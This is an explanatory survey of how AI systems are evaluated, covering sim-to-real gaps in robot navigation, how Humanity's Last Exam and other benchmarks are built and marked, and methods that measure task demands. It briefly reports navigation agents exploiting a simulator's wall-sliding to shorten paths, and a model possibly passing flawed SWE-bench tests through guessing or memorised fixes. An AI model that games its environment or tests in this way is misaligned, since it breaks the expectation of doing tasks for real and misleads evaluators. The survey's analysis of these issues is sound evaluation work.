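| Comparison of simulation with reality | Challenge settings | Adjusted settings |
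|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents whose SPL order reversed, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Under the challenge settings, nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. One cause was *sliding*. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, and the agents had learned to use this to cut corners, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched a wall. The simulation software measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even where that line passed through a wall, so some paths appeared shorter than any possible route.

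Kadian and colleagues tried different settings for sliding and random movement errors, and got the best correlations with both turned off. But they chose these settings using the same nine agents and room they used to report the improvement, so 0.875 may overstate the correlation for other robots and buildings. The agents were also similar, with the same basic network but different sensors and training settings.

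*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that differ much more. Its *end-to-end* policies use one neural network to turn camera images directly into movements. The *modular* method builds a map, then uses a learned component to choose where to search and a conventional planner to steer. The *classical* method uses the same map but always sends the robot to the nearest unexplored area. The table compares success rates on a simulated benchmark with those from ten episodes in one real home.

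| Method | Simulation | Real home |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, simulator's camera settings | 77% | 0% |
| End-to-end, robot's camera settings | 71% | 0% |
| Same, with object recognition trained on real images | 61% | 10% |
| Same, trained only by imitation | 48% | 30% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 90% |

Of the end-to-end policies, the one that performed worst in simulation performed best in reality. The first policy succeeded in 80% of episodes in a simulated copy of the home, so the home itself was not unusually hard. Gervet and colleagues blame the difference between simulated and real images, which the other two methods largely avoid by working from a map.

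They then tested three methods in six homes, with 60 episodes each. The modular method succeeded in 90%, the classical one in 80% and the end-to-end policy in 23%. The end-to-end policy had scored 48% in simulation, so its drop was still large, but about half the size of the one they report. They compare the 23% with 77%, which was the score of a different policy, the one that did best in simulation.

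Even the modular method, which scored similarly in simulation and in reality, failed for different reasons in each. In reality, most of its errors came from the depth sensor, which can misread mirrors and television screens. In simulation, they came mainly from flaws in the building scans, so a developer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have worked on the wrong problem.

Recent tests of robots that follow written instructions also found a large gap between simulated and real-world performance. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested two systems in ten real places, including libraries, cafés, homes and a garden. Each system attempted ten tasks per place, once each, with no prior knowledge of the scene. One system, which relied on a single forward-facing colour camera,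 succeeded in 61% of episodes on a simulated benchmark and 22% in the real places. The other, which combined a panoramic camera with a laser scanner and a separate route planner, succeeded in 66% of simulated episodes and 51% of real ones.

The tasks differed between simulation and the real test, however. In the real test, 30 of the 100 instructions were of harder kinds, such as "I'm feeling tired. Take me to the bed", or required the robot to turn back. The planner-based system completed seven of these and 44 of the 70 ordinary step-by-step instructions. Its 63% success rate on the ordinary instructions was close to its simulated score. The camera-only system completed only 15 of the 70, or 21%, so the harder instructions do not explain its lower score in the real test. It hit something in 51% of episodes, compared with 7% for the planner-based system, and each collision ended the episode.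 Wang and colleagues caution that the two systems differed in sensors, mapping and control as well as in design, so the test cannot show which difference mattered most.

The real-world test also showed a weakness in the usual 3-metre rule. When Wang and colleagues required the robot to stop where the instruction said, for example outside a door rather than just short of it, the planner-based system's success rate fell from 51% to 37%. The system came within 3 metres of the goal at some point in 67% of episodes, so it often got close but failed to stop.

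*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for robots picking up objects, although this is weak evidence about navigation. A simulator can also miss a difference between policies that matters on the real robot. Abi Hana and colleagues tested two policies on a course of parked robots and trolleys in the digital twin of the Idealworks hall, where the policies succeeded in 72.0% and 71.0% of runs. In about 30 runs each on the real course, the first succeeded in 54.8% and the second, which had trained with the photorealistic images, in 83.3%. The two courses matched only approximately, so the simulated and real percentages are not directly comparable, but the simulated scores would have given a developer no reason to choose the better policy.

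## How is a benchmark for a language model built and marked?

A navigation simulator can calculate whether an agent reached its goal, but most questions for a language model have no simulator to check the answer. A person has to write each question and its correct answer, and then a person or a program compares the model's response with that answer.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a good example because its designers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), described how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and other researchers have since checked the result. It has 2,500 academic questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a tomb inscription in Palmyrene script. The Center for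 AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released the test in early 2025.

### From single tasks to broad suites

Test sets of this kind are older than language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) mentions a speech benchmark from 1987 and ImageNet, a test of image labelling. A neural network's clear win on ImageNet in 2012 started a boom in deep learning. Each benchmark covered one task, and language researchers also had separate tests for tasks such as translation and summarising.

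GLUE (2018) combined nine tests of language understanding into one score. Developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of their model on each task's training examples, much as RL researchers train a new agent for each Atari game. MMLU (2020) has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model answers them all without this fine-tuning, with at most five worked examples in the prompt. The 204 tasks in BIG-bench (2022), which came from about 450 contributors, include finding checkmate in one move and guessing films from emoji.

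Developers could still choose which tests to report. HELM, a Stanford University project that also began in 2022, ran 30 models on the same tests under the same conditions. Before that, the average model had results for only 18% of HELM's core tests.

### Choosing and writing the questions

Designers first decide what to measure. HLE uses questions with short, checkable answers and excludes open-ended questions and matters of opinion. This limits what a score can show. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would indicate expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently. RL researchers make a similar choice when they pick games, although a game already has a goal and a scoring system.

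Nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics and graduates, contributed questions to HLE. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and contributors whose questions they accepted could become co-authors. Each submission included the question, the answer and a written solution.

Procgen's software can generate a practically unlimited number of new game levels, but there was no comparable way to produce HLE's expert questions. Benchmarks like HLE are therefore small and fixed, and their published questions may end up in a model's training data.

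### Filtering by difficulty

Contributors could submit a question to HLE only after several leading models had tried to answer it. A question with an exact answer passed only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

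This filter partly caused the low scores at launch. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model scored 8.0%. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score up to 4.8% on average. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

A filter of this kind also raises the proportion of faulty questions. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of the sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to one of them is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

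RL researchers also filter tasks, but they sometimes remove hard ones, whereas HLE leaves out questions that existing models could answer. Atari 100k, for example, leaves out games that existing methods could not learn quickly.

The organisers later removed questions whose answers were easy to look up. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test's official results page, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it. People then checked each one.

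The organisers also kept a private set of questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on similar private ones may have memorised some of the public ones. Scale Labs does not report scores on the private set, so outsiders cannot yet make this comparison. In RL, the counterparts are Procgen's test levels and the four secret games in its 2020 competition.

### Errors in the answer key

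In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse checked the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research and estimated that about 29% of the answers conflicted with it. FutureHouse noted that HLE's instructions did not require reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited the whole test. Experts checked each question, answer and written solution, and several models attempted each question eight times to reveal disagreements with the answer key. In the audit, 668 questions passed without changes. Two independent expert teams proposed repairs to many of the others, and a final group of experts approved 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

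Many of the revised questions had faults only in the written solution, which plays no part in marking, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. One question with a wrong answer concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The answer key gave less than 100%, on the grounds that hardware introduces tiny rounding differences, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%.

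The auditors then compared models' scores on the original and revised versions, using only the questions without images. The last two columns cover only questions where the auditors changed the problem or the answer.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
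| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 10 percentage points on the whole test and 38 on the changed questions. If all of the gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only test. The errors lowered every model's score but left these four models in the same order. Some of the gain may also come from the auditors' method, since they used models' answers as evidence when deciding which answer keys to correct.

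Models taking HLE also state how confident they are in each answer. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Some of its apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

An Atari game has no answer key that could contain errors. The closest equivalent to such an error in reinforcement learning is a fault in the simulator, such as the one that let navigation agents slide along walls.

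### Fixing the prompt, the budget and the tools

HLE's standard prompt asks the model for its reasoning, a final answer and a confidence level. RL researchers similarly standardise test conditions by agreeing on sticky actions or a time limit. The wording of a prompt can change a language model's score, but RL has no real counterpart to this wording because an Atari agent receives only the screen.

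Evaluators also have to decide how much text a model may write before it answers. Phan and colleagues grouped responses by length and found that accuracy rose with each doubling, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. Models may write more on questions they are more likely to get wrong, so the fall does not show that longer reasoning made the answers worse.

Tools make a larger difference. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. Because HLE's answers are public, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test. A second model also read the records of each attempt, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if Claude had found it on such a site.

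### Marking the answers

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but a model can get some right by chance. If it can answer 30% of the questions and picks at random among five options on the rest, it scores 30% + 70%/5 = 44% on average. The human-normalised score for Atari subtracts the result of random play, while most language benchmarks report the raw percentage.

With exact match, a program compares the model's answer with the reference character by character. Guessing rarely works, but the program may reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In 2025 the AI company Hugging Face installed a more flexible checker for the mathematics questions on its leaderboard. The same models then scored an average of 4.66 percentage points higher on those questions.

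For programming tasks, evaluators can run the model's code against a set of tests. This is the closest counterpart to an RL environment, because the outcome depends on what the code does. But the tests can miss faults. In 2023, Liu and colleagues added many more tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 88% to 76%.

Tests can also reject good code. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real bugs in published software. In 2024 OpenAI had professional developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept 500 better tasks as SWE-bench Verified. In 2026 it re-examined 138 of these that a model had often failed, and found serious flaws in at least 59%, or about 82 tasks. By June of that year Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a table in R&D World (2026).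 It failed at most about 23 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed most of the flawed ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, or its training data may have included the original fixes.

A second language model can judge the responses and accept equivalent answers that exact match would reject. HLE uses OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each response with the reference answer. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or judging prompt could change some borderline marks, for example when the judge has to decide how precise a number must be.

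Judges are less reliable when there is no reference answer. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of paired responses. When both GPT-4 and human experts chose a winner, they agreed in 85% of cases, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer judges may be more consistent. Evaluators can easily check this by running each comparison in both orders.

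The last method is to let people vote. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare responses from two unnamed models, and the site converts the votes into ratings like those in chess. The site's researchers found in 2024 that users agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time. Voters can favour long or neatly formatted answers over correct ones, so the site introduced rankings that adjust for style. Developers can also enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

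Evaluators using any of these methods also have to decide how to count refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions in an independent test and scored 53%. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it answered.

### Combining the results

A benchmark's score is usually the share of items the model got right. Evaluators often use a weighted average of scores to compare models across several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests in four categories: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Each category counts for 25% of the index.

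The ranking depends on these weights. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led four tests that together carry 45% of the weight but was behind Claude Opus 5.5 in coding, so an index that gave coding more weight could have had a different leader.

Most language tests already use percentages, so evaluators can average them without the rescaling that Atari scores need. But 60% on an easy test does not mean the same as 60% on a hard one. The scoring rules also differ within the index. On one test of automated office work, a model gets no credit for completing a task if it breaks a safety rule.

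### Who provides the human baseline?

In Atari, one professional tester's scores usually define 1 on each game's scale. On a language benchmark, 100% normally means that every answer matches the key. Designers have obtained a separate figure for human performance in several ways.

For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers a short training session and then took the majority answer of five people on each question, so their human baseline of 87.1 is a group's score rather than an individual's. On MMLU, crowdworkers answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. The expert score of about 90% is an estimate based largely on the scores of the top 5% of people who had taken the original exams, and no group of experts took the whole test.

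GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023, has a more direct human baseline. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they had web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

Nobody is an expert in all of HLE's subjects, and Phan and colleagues list only models in their main results table. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* says that human experts score about 90% in their own fields. That figure is hard to reconcile with the audits, because experts working independently could not match the answer key so often if about a quarter of the text-only questions needed changes. Even if the figure is correct, it describes many specialists who each answer a small part of the test, while a model has to answer all of it.

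### Saturation and replacement

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, which is partly why HLE was created. The table shows how quickly scores on HLE have risen since.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
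| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's own results, which the software company Vellum reproduced. Scale Labs tests every model with the same prompt and judge, and the top score on its results page is 54.8%. In May 2026 the top score on that page was 46.4%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Even a perfect model would not reach 100%. Suppose 26% of the questions are faulty, as the audit's results suggest for the text-only part. A model that answered all the sound questions correctly and matched the original answer key on 20% of the faulty ones, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would score about 79%. Scale Labs calls this limit a noise ceiling.

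Benchmarks saturate quickly partly because designers set the difficulty just beyond the models they have. HLE's filter removed questions that models could answer in late 2024, but it could not screen out those that later models would be able to answer. Developers also compete on well-known tests, so they have an incentive to improve the skills those tests measure.

When agents became good at Atari games, researchers made the same games hard again by changing the rules, for example by limiting practice to 100,000 actions. Question writers have fewer ways to do this and usually need new questions. Artificial Analysis now lists HLE, GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and a harder version of MMLU among its older tests. Its index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions. HLE also has a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. The September 2026 update corrects errors and replaces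 some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

Other designers have moved to research problems. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second round of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), uses easy questions to test whether models answer consistently.

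Many newer tests give the model a task to carry out with tools. Six of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index allow tools, and these six account for 70% of its weight. In Terminal-Bench, a model types commands into a computer, and a program then checks whether it has completed the task. The APEX-Agents test contains tasks from banking, law and consulting that would take a professional several hours. The best model completes 75.5% of them, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

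These tests bring language-model evaluation closer to RL evaluation, because the final state of the environment can determine the result, as it does when a navigation agent chooses DONE. But the model still normally gets no practice episodes.

Agent tests saturate too. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, according to the R&D World table. By October, Artificial Analysis was using version 4.0, on which Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 64%. The new version has only 66 tasks, so each is worth 1.5 percentage points.

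## How can the demands of a task be measured?

To estimate a capability from test results, an evaluator has to measure the demands of each item. The usual approach puts the system's capability and the task's demand on the same scale and subtracts one from the other. The difference is the *margin*, m, and the logistic function turns it into a probability of success:

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. The curve is S-shaped, so a small increase in capability raises the probability most on tasks near the system's limit.

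The demands of a task in a simulated arena are easy to obtain because the software that builds the task already specifies how far away the reward is, how large it is and whether a wall hides it. A question about a Palmyrene tomb inscription doesn't come with this information, so someone has to judge how much knowledge and reasoning it requires, or measure how long people take to answer it.

### Distance and size in the Animal-AI arena

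Burden and colleagues applied this idea to the Animal-AI Olympics, the 2019 competition in a simulated arena. They used the records of 68 agents on 69 tasks that required little more than spotting a reward and moving to it. They had no information about how the agents worked.

The method, called a *measurement layout*, is a set of equations that connects the features of a task to the abilities of a system, and those abilities to the system's chance of success.

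The evaluator first lists the task's features. Here, the features were the distance to the reward (0 to 5.3 in the study's units), the reward's size (0 to 1.9, reversed so that smaller rewards have higher numbers), whether it was in front of, beside or behind the agent, and whether it was to the left or right.

Then the evaluator chooses which abilities to estimate. The layout includes a navigation ability, measured on the same scale as distance, and a visual ability, measured on the same scale as size. If the distances were in metres, an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres would do well when rewards were much closer than that and fail when they were much farther away. The layout also includes the agent's preference for left or right, and a noise level for erratic results that the features do not explain.

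*Linking functions* are the equations that combine features and abilities:

navigation = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + behind/2) + side preference × side)

vision = σ(visual ability − size demand)

The value of "behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one beside it and 1 for one behind it, so a reward directly behind counts as one and a half times as far away. "Side" is −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right. An agent that prefers the right therefore gets a bonus when the reward is on the right and a penalty when it is on the left. The layout multiplies the results for navigation and vision to get the chance of success, then adjusts it for noise.

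Multiplication is appropriate when a task needs both abilities, because an agent that cannot see the reward gains nothing from moving well. In an invented example, an agent's navigation ability exceeds the demand by 1 and its visual ability exceeds the demand by 2. The logistic function converts these margins into chances of success of 0.73 and 0.88, so the overall chance is 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.64. If one ability could make up for the other, the evaluator might take the mean instead, which is 0.81. An evaluator who wrongly used the mean would expect 81% success, observe 64%, and conclude that the agent's abilities were lower than they are.

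The last step is Bayesian inference, in which a computer program estimates the agent's abilities from its record. The program starts by treating every level of navigation and visual ability as equally likely. For any combination of abilities, side preference and noise, the equations give the probability of the agent's actual successes and failures. Combinations that make this record more probable receive more weight. For example, if an agent reaches small rewards nearby but misses large ones far away, most of the weight goes to combinations with good vision and poor navigation. The program then draws 2,000 combinations according to these weights. Their average is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. The calculation uses only one agent's results, so adding a new agent to the competition would not change other agents' profiles.

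The profiles distinguished between agents that had nearly the same total score. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation of the estimate.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Navigation (0–5.3) | Vision (0–1.9) | Noise (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daydayup | 52% | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 | 0.48 |
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 | 0.22 |
| sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 | 0.31 |
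| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 | 0.26 |

According to these estimates, daydayup's developers should have worked on its vision, and AirbrainNM's developers on its navigation. The agents Thursday and MadStorks solved about the same share of the tasks (30% and 28%). According to the layout, however, Thursday has the higher navigation ability (0.71 against 0.39), and its low score is partly due to a strong preference for the right.

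These differences are tentative. The gap in vision between sparklemotion and cocel is about as large as the uncertainty in either estimate, and 69 tasks is a small sample for estimating four quantities.

Burden and colleagues also checked whether the profiles predict results. They hid a fifth of the tasks, estimated each agent's profile from the rest and predicted its success on the hidden ones, repeating this 15 times. For agents that solved between 20% and 70% of the tasks, these predictions were better than ones based on the agent's overall success rate. The layout helps less with agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, because the overall rate already predicts their results well. The published equations also fit the best agents poorly. They give at most an 87% chance of success, even with the highest visual ability and the largest reward, yet several agents solved 99%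 of the tasks.

### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true abilities of the Olympics agents, so the researchers also tested their method on 30 invented agents with known profiles. One team created these agents and simulated their results on tests of *object permanence*, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. A second team built a measurement layout and tried to recover the profiles without seeing them.

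The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at identifying agents that understood object permanence but had some other weakness, such as poor memory. But it failed to spot those that only imitated the ability, for instance by going to where the reward was last visible.

One invented agent had object permanence only in tasks with a reward hidden under a cup. The layout had no feature for the type of task, so the agent's failures elsewhere counted as evidence that it lacked object permanence. The layout also inferred that the agent had trouble with platforms, because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 for all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. Estimates of an agent's abilities can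 therefore be wrong even when distance and size are measured exactly, if the layout omits a feature that affects the agent's behaviour.

### Rating the demands of written questions

Evaluators of language models have to judge demands that they cannot get from a simulator. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

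ADeLe uses 18 *rubrics*, or written rating guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the item does not require the ability, to 5 and above, and gives three example items for each level.

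In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes away, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver must say where Sally will look when she returns. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from "all A are B" and "no C are D" may rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding minds.

The rubric for working time rates an item's length separately from how advanced it is. An item with ten simple additions, all of which must be right, is harder than one addition because there are more chances to make a mistake. The arithmetic is no more advanced, so only the rating for time should rise. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard an item is to guess, as the percentage chance that a random guess is wrong. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75.

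The researchers applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required almost 290,000 ratings. Paying people to do this would have been very expensive, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each item on each rubric. They then ran 15 language models on all the items. The ratings also let researchers check whether a benchmark requires the abilities its designers meant to test.

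To estimate a model's ability in one area, such as knowledge of the natural sciences, the researchers keep only the items where no other demand is rated higher than that one. Otherwise, a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic. They group the remaining items by level, calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to those rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

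For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 items met the condition for natural sciences. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. This ability measure has a practical advantage over an ordinary score because it stays the same when the mix of items changes. If an evaluator repeated the hardest items 500 times each, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3.

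An ability estimate is less certain when it is above the level of the hardest items. The researchers make every curve fall to zero at level 20 and give that assumed point half the total weight in the fit. If a model still answers most level-5 items correctly, its estimate depends partly on this assumption.

Across the 15 models, size mattered most for knowledge. The models that write out their reasoning before answering were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and understanding minds, although the estimates for understanding minds rest on only about 300 items. Differences in how demanding the tests are can explain some conflicting reports about whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, the same model can score above 90% on less demanding reasoning tests and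 below 15% on harder ones.

### How well do the ratings predict success?

A profile allows a rough prediction of whether a system will succeed at a task. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels below what the task demands.

For their main test, the researchers used a more flexible method. For each model, they trained a small statistical program on the model's right and wrong answers to some items. The program then used the ratings and guessability of other items to predict whether the model would answer them correctly. These predictions show how informative the ratings are, but they do not directly test the 18 ability estimates, which the program did not use.

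The main measure of these predictions is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen item that the model got wrong. A value of 1 means that the program always ranks such pairs correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

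AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one correctly answered item and one wrongly answered item, in which a program gives the correctly answered item the higher chance of success. Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right. In an invented example, a program gives three correctly answered items chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrongly answered items chances of 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. If it predicts success for items with a chance above 0.5 and failure for the rest, three of its five predictions are right, an accuracy of 60%.

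Accuracy can also be high when a program has learned nothing about individual items. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the ADeLe items correctly, so a program that always predicted success for o1 would have an accuracy of 84% but an AUROC of 0.5.

A chart by the ADeLe Team, the group behind the method, shows an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on new items from tasks that the prediction program had already seen, and 0.851 on tasks it had not seen. Microsoft's summary wrongly presents the first figure as an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

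Zhou and colleagues also compared their ratings with two other ways to predict success. One used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the words in the question. The other used a language model fine-tuned to predict the result from the question. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
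|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model, though the program that uses them trains in four seconds instead of 300 hours. On new material, the ratings do better. A program that learns from wording can pick up clues that work only within one benchmark, whereas a rating for logical reasoning is supposed to mean the same thing in every benchmark.

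The results for new benchmarks are the closest to practical use. GPT-4o's AUROC was still 0.826 there, but o1's fell to 0.710. An evaluator could use such predictions to choose which answers to check first. At 0.710, however, the program would rank a correctly answered item below a wrongly answered one almost three times in ten, so its predictions would be a poor basis for skipping checks.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

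The rubrics reflect their authors' views about which abilities matter. Zhou and colleagues adapted a list based on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research, then added fields of knowledge and measures such as working time. Google DeepMind and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development have published different lists. The ADeLe Team argues that the starting list matters little as long as researchers test how well it predicts results and keep the dimensions that improve the predictions.

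The predictions show that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over to new tasks, but not that each rating measures the ability it is named after. Several ratings tend to rise together, and the rating for abstraction has a correlation above 0.8 with two others. If GPT-4o confused abstraction with logical reasoning, the predictions could remain good while the explanation of a model's failures was wrong. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the dimensions predict success almost as well as the full set.

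A different concern is that GPT-4o, which rated the items, was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. It may have given higher ratings to items that it was itself likely to get wrong. This cannot explain most of the result, because the same ratings predicted Llama 3.1 405B's results nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.870 on familiar tasks, although the two models could share some weaknesses.

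The researchers also had five people rate a sample of items and agree on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with these levels averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This makes it unlikely that the ratings are arbitrary, although people can misjudge how hard an item is for a model. *Scales++* (2025) also relies on GPT-4o's ratings, which it uses to choose smaller sets of test items, so any systematic errors in them would carry over.

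The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The strongest of the 15 was o1, which newer models have far outscored on Humanity's Last Exam. ADeLe has few items at level 5 or above, so it cannot measure such models precisely. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder items and a second set of rubrics that would divide the top level into levels from 5 to 10 and above. The weaker predictions for o1 on new benchmarks are also a concern, because today's leading models, like o1, reason at length before they answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to the shortage of hard items, an explanation that new data could test.

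### Human working time as the only demand

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a single demand, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

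The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and gives them the same instructions as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task length is two hours. The model then attempts each task six times, using a harness that gives it tools.

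METR fits a logistic curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling of a task's length counts as an equal step. One way to write it is

P(success) = σ(b × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task, H is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is again a capability minus a demand. Suppose, as an invented example, that H is two hours and b is 0.7. The model then has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

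The table shows how the estimates have grown. The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
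| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

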